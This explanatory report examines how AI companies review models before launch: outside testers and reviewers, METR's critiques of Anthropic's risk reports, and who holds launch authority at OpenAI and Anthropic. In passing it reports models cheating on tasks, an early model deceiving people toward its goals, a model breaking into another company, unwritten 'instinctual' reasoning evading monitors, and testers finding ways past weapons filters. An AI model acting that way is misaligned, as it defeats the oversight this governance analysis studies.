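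OpenAI has sometimes chosen to take longer. In August 2026, just after one of its models broke into another company, it paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment, put its largest planned run on hold and, as The Next Web reported, held back a significant share of its research on Astra. Two weeks later it had enough evidence to classify Astra. This shows that the company can choose to make time for evidence, at least after an incident like the break-in.

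The argument about weeks and months reflects a disagreement about where safety evidence should come from. OpenAI prefers what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and improving the safeguards as problems appear. If that works, it matters less that testing before launch is short. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and criticised this approach in an essay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. Both sides can cite the same events. The long-running model's early trial with staff revealed faults that tests had missed, and those faults did little harm. Learning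 from failures is reasonable while they stay that small, but it offers little protection if the first serious failure is catastrophic.

### How a fixed launch date shows in the evidence

Suppose a company has announced a launch for Thursday, and the reviewers get the Capabilities Report on Tuesday evening. They can still ask for a deep dive, but that would mean moving a date that customers, the press and the sales team already know. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which may make it even harder to ask for three more weeks. The group will probably look for something it can fix by Thursday.

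A tight schedule also affects which version of the model people test. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so testers who need several weeks have to start with a checkpoint, a version saved during training. The Financial Times reported complaints about this in 2025, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it released. That may well usually be true, but small late changes can alter behaviour, as OpenAI found that year when it had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

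Staff can rerun the automated tests on the final version overnight, but they can't repeat a month of expert work. A report may therefore combine fresh automated results with expert findings about a slightly different, earlier version. The 3/n limit also applies only to the version that passed the tests. Readers could easily miss this if they see a single model name at the top of the report, so the report should give the exact version and date for each result.

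Unfinished work is harder to judge. OpenAI's Safeguards Report covers "planned" safeguards and has a place for notable limitations, so staff can record, for instance, that they have tested a misuse monitor only in English and will test other languages by the end of the month. That may be fine if the company limits the first release to a few hundred English-speaking customers it knows well. If it releases the model worldwide and the case for safety depends on the monitor, reviewers are approving a safeguard they haven't seen work in other languages. After the launch, the same staff will be busy with the next model, and the pressure to finish the old tests will have largely gone. An auditor could learn a lot by checking how many of the unfinished items from the previous launch the company ever completed.

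## Outside testers and outside reviewers

Outsiders can test a model, review the company's argument that the model is safe, or check whether the company followed its own rules. Companies often call all of this "independent evaluation", which makes it easy to assume that an outsider checked more than it did. Testers who spent a week attacking a model's safeguards may never have seen the company's case for releasing it, and reviewers who read that case may not know whether the promised tests took place.

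### Who does which job

Most outsiders who work on launches are testers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test new models for dangerous abilities and look for ways around the models' safeguards. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people in pursuit of a goal, and SecureBio concentrates on biological risks. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete by itself, measured by how long they would take a person.

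Outside reviewers, unlike testers, assess the company's safety argument. They read its risk assessment, ask for the evidence behind it and work out whether the conclusion follows. METR has published at least five such reviews for Anthropic since October 2025.

Of the jobs outsiders do, checking whether a company kept its own rules is the rarest. Anthropic plans a yearly outside review, and an internal check in 2024 suggests what it might find. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The delay hardly matters, but leaving out those techniques could have made a model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic judged that risk to be low.

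In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its role has grown since then. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a September 2026 commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

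Two organisations with similar names do none of these jobs. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that gives OpenAI feedback on which risks to consider. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are evaluation groups, has written a standard for how independent evaluators should work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI promises very little outside review. Under its Preparedness Framework, it brings in outside testers if it decides a deployment warrants them and if suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group can ask an outside expert for an opinion on the evidence but doesn't have to. In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Neither document guarantees outsiders a set amount of time or access, rules out conflicts of interest, or specifies who may publish the findings. OpenAI could release a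 model at the High threshold without any outside testing and still comply with both.

In practice OpenAI has often done more, for example by having METR evaluate GPT-5 in 2025. Its wording also has an advantage over Anthropic's, because any outside opinion OpenAI asks for can go to the Safety Advisory Group while the group is still assessing the proposed deployment.

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets much firmer terms for outside review, but Anthropic has to apply them only when two conditions are met. The Risk Report has to cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The public version also has to be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term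 Benefit Trust can decide that a report is redacted to that extent. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen would not trigger a review if it fell short of the AI research threshold, however much of the report Anthropic redacted.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, criticised these narrow conditions soon after the policy came out in February 2026 and warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic had already said that no well-established organisations existed for this kind of review. Williams and Freund suggested that it could help create them by committing to use them. The criticism is a little weaker now, because in April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust did not use this power for the August report and argues that it should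 next time. METR did review parts of that report, at Anthropic's invitation.

When section 3.6 does apply, the reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous abilities and of how such tests can mislead. Their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the trust's approval.

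The reviewers get the whole Risk Report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, although Anthropic may divide the sections among several organisations. They assess whether the report contains enough information and how good its reasoning is, and they identify where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They also judge whether Anthropic's redactions for the public version are reasonable. They can't publish confidential information, but they can criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct during the review. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to accept or answer their recommendations.

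### METR's objections to Anthropic's reports

In its reviews so far, METR has agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, but has criticized the evidence Anthropic used to reach that conclusion.

The series began with a pilot report on sabotage, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a model acting by itself in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so its monitors would probably notice a plot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that simple bad intentions might never appear in the model's written reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do significant "instinctual" reasoning without writing it down, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model wasn't very capable.

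METR had two larger objections to the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) questioned tests that relied on artificial scenarios, which the model might recognise. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring the model's abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, but it cautions that it hadn't searched for cheating in the same way both times. METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do, and relied mainly on a small staff survey.

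That survey caused more problems in the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's standard tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticised the framing, because a heading told employees that the survey was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

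Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant error in its original review and dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of those conversations. Following up only the worrying answers is a bad method in any case, because any mistaken "no" would have stayed in the results.

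METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented there. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) made a similar point about the sabotage report, saying it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been on the market for weeks without a major incident. This reasoning was sensible for a review after launch, but a reviewer advising before launch wouldn't have had evidence from public use.

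METR reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. METR's much deeper *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

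Reviewers can also miss whatever they aren't asked to look at. METR did not review the sections of the February report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later discovered that it had been running contractors' conversations with its models without the usual bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the February assessment hadn't considered the platforms those contractors used. Anthropic changed its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. An outside biologist might not have caught the omission either, because nothing in the report would have pointed to it. A tip from outside the company revealed a second failure on the same platforms.

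### Who chooses and pays

Outside reviewers may be lenient with a company that chooses them, because it might not choose them again. The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one. The new system differed in four ways:

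- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a sample of plants and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many auditors had reported readings just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant whose emissions were too high. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

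The result suggests that professional pride can't be relied on to keep auditors honest. Smoke is fairly simple to measure, yet auditors got it badly wrong when their clients wanted a low number. The same incentives would probably also affect a vaguer judgment, such as whether the remaining risk from a model is "low".

But an AI company can't tell from the experiment which reform to copy, because the researchers changed all four things together. The improvement might have come mainly from the repeat measurements, which are also the hardest part to transfer. A second team can rerun a sample of a tester's attacks on a model, and somebody probably should pay for that, but nobody can go back and measure the chance of a catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure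 whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company may also have trained its models to do well on the available tests.

The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could punish them for breaking the limit, which gave them a reason to clean up after an honest audit. METR cannot punish Anthropic. Random assignment would be difficult too, because only a handful of organisations can do this work. A regulator or a shared fund could still choose among them, instead of the company under review. Anthropic has given up some control over the choice by requiring the trust's approval.

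METR is probably more vulnerable to losing access to models than to losing money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so it is unlikely to need fees from Anthropic, but an evaluator that specialises in frontier models can't do much if the companies stop inviting it in. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for having no remedy when an evaluator softens a report to keep future access. Bak-Coleman also says that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be negotiating for a job at a company while writing about its models.

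Gyges has a similar worry about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might well have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rules would exclude a METR reviewer who lived with an Anthropic employee, but not one who had lunch with that employee every day. Some of these ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to find a flaw in a safety argument have often trained, worked or lived with the people who wrote it. METR's repeated criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, though they might still affect how it words its conclusions.

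### Access, timing and the right to publish

Anthropic's terms for METR changed considerably during 2026.

| Anthropic document | Material METR used | Anthropic's rights over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (review published in March) | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction |
| February Risk Report, research section (May) | Unpublished supporting document and correspondence | Veto and redaction |
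| August Risk Report, misalignment section (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto and redaction |
| August Risk Report, research section (November) | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction |

METR learned more because it could ask Anthropic questions. In private correspondence about Opus 4.6, Anthropic told METR that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic also said that one of its tests of covert misbehaviour had a flawed method. METR published both facts. It became slightly less worried about that test and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in others.

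On some questions, an outside reviewer who works from documents can still do little more than ask the company and trust its answer. For the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. It also asked whether any employees had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

Giving outside testers better access can mean that the public sees less of the evidence behind their conclusions. In November, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.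 That concern is legitimate, and METR was able to publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Still, a reader who disagrees with METR has little evidence for challenging its conclusions. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements like these, based on evidence other researchers can't see.

Anthropic could veto publication outright, but it didn't do so for any of the reviews in the table. For the first two, it had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing appeared. But a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften its wording from the start, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

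The arrangement that began in October removed the veto. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff have access comparable to an employee's and can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's consent. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment and desks in its offices, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes and that METR has too few staff for the job. Both points are fair. Six people can't follow everything that happens at a company of Anthropic's size, but they can choose where to look, which the earlier reviewers mostly couldn't.

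OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI called this a first phase, so it may still grant that access.

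Timing limits an outsider's influence as much as access does. Under section 3.6, Anthropic's reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then. If they approve it on 1 June and it goes to the board that day, the reviewers could receive it on 8 June and publish on 8 July, more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it usually seeks some feedback from trusted outsiders before approval. It wants eventually to have the full review finished before the board sees the report, but has not committed to that.

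Even 30 days may be too short. METR took 52 days to finish reviewing a single section of the February report after Anthropic supplied the supporting evidence. The sabotage review took 21 days. The November review appeared nearly four months after the date of the August report's assessment of Anthropic's models. Waiting for reviews of this quality before launch would delay most products by weeks. Reviewers could shorten the wait by starting during training, which is one of the better arguments for having them on site.

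### Findings that changed a model or its safeguards

METR's reviews have mostly improved Anthropic's documents. After METR commented on drafts of the 2025 pilot report, the number of significant problems it listed fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine. Anthropic (2025) says that its later edits focused on clarifying the existing situation "rather than introducing new safeguards". Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 report likewise led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. A clearer report is easier to challenge, but it doesn't change the model. METR also recommended a change to the safeguards themselves, asking Anthropic to expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%.

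Testers have had a more direct effect. In spring 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people so often in pursuit of its goals that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even to staff, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Anthropic had found similar problems itself and traced them largely to the early version's tendency to follow almost any instruction from the people who set it up, including harmful ones. It trained the model further before releasing it that May. Apollo hadn't tested the final version, so the evidence that the fix had worked came from Anthropic. Because Anthropic already knew about the fault, it is hard to say how much Apollo's warning added.

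The government institutes deserve more of the credit for changes to Anthropic's filters against weapons requests. Anthropic said in September 2025 that the British and American institutes had tested several versions of these filters, including before it deployed them on its models. The testers found ways to hide harmful requests in coded text. They also found a general method of getting past the filters. Anthropic redesigned part of the system in response, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness. Finding these weaknesses took months of repeated testing, by testers who had information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have had.

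OpenAI published a similar account that month. The UK institute had begun attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May, before the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes in enforcement and new training for its filters. The institute's American counterpart found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already on the market.

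All these accounts come from the companies, which are more likely to publicise a flaw they fixed than one they didn't. Still, the accounts suggest that outside testing worked because the testers had early versions and enough time to try again after each fix, and because they reported specific faults that an engineer could reproduce. A company can act on a working attack much more easily than on an opinion that its reasoning is weak, particularly when a launch date is approaching.

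Outside findings can also lead a company to change safeguards that aren't tied to a particular launch. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

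## Who makes the launch decision inside the company

Outsiders can warn a company about a model, but the company decides whether to release it. Usually safety staff make a recommendation and executives make the decision. This division matters mainly when they disagree, because the executives can launch the model against the staff's advice. To judge whether a company could hold back a profitable model, it therefore helps to know what its rules provide for in a disagreement and who chose the people giving the advice.

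### What OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group three ways to respond to the report on a model's safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend better ones or different release conditions, such as selling only to vetted customers. The framework doesn't list the option of advising that a model never be released, although the group could get much the same result by asking for safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

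The chief executive or a delegate, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", then makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and chair. The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so if six of seven members wanted another month of testing and the chair didn't, the group could apparently still recommend release. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its record of the group's reasoning must include the six objections.

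Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI wants a mix of experience and fresh perspectives, which is sensible in a field that changes this fast. But short terms also let leadership replace a member who objects too often by waiting for the term to end, instead of removing them. Members come from different parts of the company, and the framework doesn't exclude people who run products.

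Leadership can also decide "without the SAG's participation", because OpenAI doesn't want the group to be able to "filibuster". The worry is reasonable, since a group that kept asking for one more study could block a launch without having to defend that decision. But OpenAI could solve that problem with a deadline, for example by giving the group ten working days and letting leadership go ahead if no recommendation arrived. The actual rule lets the chief executive decide on the first day. Staff would still have to run the tests and send the group the results, but apparently nobody would have to wait for the group to read them.

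The framework also sets a safety standard without clearly binding leadership to the group's judgment of whether a model meets it. Suppose the group finds that a model at the High threshold lacks sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive accepts the remaining risk and launches it. The text probably allows this, because leadership may "approve or reject" the group's recommendations. One could still argue that OpenAI would be breaking its own standard, since the people it put in charge of the assessment found that the model didn't meet it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains a firmer promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it refers readers back to the older framework for details of who decides on deployment.

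The group does have the final say on some other questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and so has a good deal of influence over what staff test for. It also settles disagreements among employees about whether to publish an incident, as 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI let the group decide these matters but kept the launch decision for the chief executive.

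### Anthropic's two approvals

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make "the ultimate determination" on whether a Risk Report is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. The officer remains responsible for approving relevant launches between reports.

This gives the officer something close to a veto, because a launch that the officer refused to approve would appear to break the policy. But Anthropic doesn't call it a veto or say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Its policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't say who appoints or can remove the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the officer's refusal might not stop a launch.

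In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can refuse a chief executive more easily than a middle manager can, but probably also owns enough of the company to lose a lot of money if a launch slips.

The officer who approves launches also has duties that can conflict with that role, including interpreting the policy, overseeing how the company carries it out and receiving reports of violations. A complaint about a launch could therefore reach the person who approved it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among those who can receive it.

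The two executives can approve a Risk Report alone unless their case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with competitors, for example that rivals' models would create most of the danger anyway. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The rule makes sense here because an executive under commercial pressure may find that argument especially attractive. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison played "a major role", and the executives who write the justification can strongly influence how large that role looks.

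The two companies also handle objections differently. Anthropic's executives must send the board and the trust both their decision and the internal feedback on the report, so the directors should see the criticism without asking for it. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. OpenAI's board can reverse a launch decision, but the framework doesn't require leadership to tell the board each time it rejects the group's advice.

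| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report and take criticism from colleagues |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who appoints the recommenders | Chief executive or a delegate | Not specified |
| Internal record of an override | The group's advice and reasons; no specific rule about leadership's reasons for rejecting them | Decision and internal feedback go to the board and the trust |
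| Public disclosure of an override | Reasons for major deployments, with no duty to mention contrary advice | Reasons in the Risk Report, with no duty to publish internal feedback |

An OpenAI employee who suspected an override could ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and compare it with what the company released. The public would depend on OpenAI to mention the disagreement when it explained the launch.

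### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Companies can let very different people or groups decide on a launch, even when their frameworks all include the accountability measures that METR counted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published in February 2025 illustrate this.

Google DeepMind required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of any model that had reached one of the company's capability thresholds. It named several internal councils that might do this. A council is harder for one impatient executive to pressure than a single decision-maker, but its members can also avoid individual responsibility if the launch goes badly.

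Microsoft's arrangement was closer to OpenAI's. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision after receiving a staff recommendation, which had to argue that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. At Meta, research or product teams reviewed the remaining risk, joined as needed by reviewers from other disciplines. A leadership team then approved the model, asked for more testing or required further safeguards.

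Google DeepMind has since widened its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

### Advice or a veto for the safety staff

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, urges OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would give the group a veto.

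There is a decent case for leaving the decision with the chief executive. A launch affects customers, staff and the company's finances as well as the risks the safety group studies, and somebody has to weigh all of them. One person can decide quickly and can't blame a committee afterwards. A safety committee that isn't responsible for keeping the company in business may have little reason to accept any risk.

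The main argument against leaving the decision to an executive is that the person responsible for revenue also judges the danger. Even an honest executive can make the wrong decision, because the company would pay for only part of a disaster. Suppose another month's work would cut the chance of a $200 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average, that work prevents $100 million of damage (0.0005 × $200 billion), so the company should wait if the delay costs it $50 million. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, with victims and governments bearing the rest, the work saves it just $10 million on average, and launching without delay is more profitable.

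Safety staff can make the opposite mistake. If people blame them for accidents but not for delays, they may insist on the extra month even when it costs $500 million. That is a reason to let someone overrule them, but not to give that power to the person whose results depend most on the launch.

The need for speed is a weaker reason than it seems for letting the chief executive decide launches alone. Urgent safety decisions are mostly decisions to stop something, and a company can let its chief executive stop a model alone while requiring others to agree to a launch. OpenAI's framework already has a fast track for its Safety Advisory Group to handle sudden risks. The argument for having one accountable person is also somewhat weaker at OpenAI, because the chief executive can delegate the decision. The framework doesn't restrict who the delegate can be, so the head of a product could presumably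 approve that product.

OpenAI has been willing to let staff stop work during training without a decision from the top. According to its August 2026 account of how it was pacing development, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By contrast, the chief executive can go ahead with a launch even if the group has serious doubts.

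A formal veto might change less than its supporters hope. If the group could block a launch, the chief executive would have a strong reason to appoint accommodating members. Members who wanted another term, or who worried about their jobs, might also avoid using the veto. Korbak and colleagues told the group in their open letter that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, an adviser who can lose a job over unwelcome advice has less power in practice than their formal role gives them. Longer terms, and a rule that only the board can remove a member, might do as much good as a veto.

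A company could also let the chief executive keep the final say but make overrides more uncomfortable. The chief executive would have to explain in writing why the launch should go ahead against the group's advice, and send that note to the board's safety committee before the release. This might take a day, and it would create some of the evidence that outsiders currently lack about whether OpenAI puts safety before money, if the committee or a regulator could later obtain it. OpenAI has a chance to add such a rule because it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

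Giving an executive the final say doesn't always lead to a launch. In September, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The advice an executive receives also depends on the people who gather the evidence. At OpenAI, a Preparedness team separate from the Safety Advisory Group assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

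In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which was based on the newspaper's report, quotes the company's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added this reply. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

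The two accounts agree that senior people are in charge of separate subjects, and differ mostly on whether those people still make up a team. It would help to know whether they share staff and a budget, and whether anyone below Jain has the job of looking at all the risks together.

Until the summer, taking an overall view was Dylan Scandinaro's job. OpenAI had hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, and about five months later moved Scandinaro to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. In May, the Frontier Governance Framework still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. OpenAI's statement to TNW named Jain but no new head of preparedness. Jain can take an overall view, but as head of safety also has many other duties.

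OpenAI probably kept to its Preparedness Framework whichever account is right. The framework assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, to leadership and to the head of the safety organisation, but doesn't require a Preparedness team. A company can therefore reorganise most of the staff behind its launch reviews without breaking any of its procedural commitments.

It is harder to say whether the change was a bad idea. A single team can notice dangers that cross subjects. For example, a cyber specialist might find a model's hacking skills manageable, and a colleague might think the same of its ability to work alone for days, even though the combination should worry them both. With a single team, outsiders also know whom to hold responsible. But TNW points out that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". Specialists who sit with the engineers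 learn about problems sooner and can get them fixed, but they may find it harder to object to a launch their own manager wants.

OpenAI could still recognise a serious risk after the reported change. On 7 August, about a week after the date the Financial Times gave for the change, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it slowed its research. This somewhat weakens the fear that nobody was left to warn of such risks. But much of the evidence about Astra may have come from work done under the old arrangement, and OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

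### Reporting lines and budgets

TNW also reports that OpenAI moved safety back into research in July, as its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Working closely with researchers helps safety staff understand new models early. But their warnings may then have to pass through managers whose main task is to build more capable models, each of whom can soften them a little before they reach the chief executive.

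Banks have faced a similar problem. The US Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and it requires the officer's pay to be consistent with giving an objective assessment of risk. An AI company could copy both rules without giving anyone a veto. These rules don't help much if the job is empty, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank for much of 2022, the year before the bank collapsed.

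Safety review also depends on resources, because staff can't recommend a test they have no means to run. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for resourcing the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic asks its Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", which sounds stronger but doesn't give the officer a budget. Safety work can take a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's new monitoring does. Researchers and paying customers can't use the chips assigned to monitoring, so the executive who allocates chips has a lot of influence over safety long before any launch decision.

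In 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to getting that share and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

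## Boards, board committees and trusts

At OpenAI and Anthropic, only the board of directors or a body attached to it can overrule the executives on a launch. OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release directly, while Anthropic has an outside trust that picks most of the directors, which is a much slower way to influence a launch. Both arrangements rely on part-time overseers to restrain full-time managers. The best evidence on whether that can work comes from OpenAI, where the board fired the chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within a week.

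### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month the company dissolved its Superalignment team. OpenAI (2024) named Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as the committee's first members. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. At first it could only advise, and Altman would be helping to examine launches he was responsible for as chief executive.

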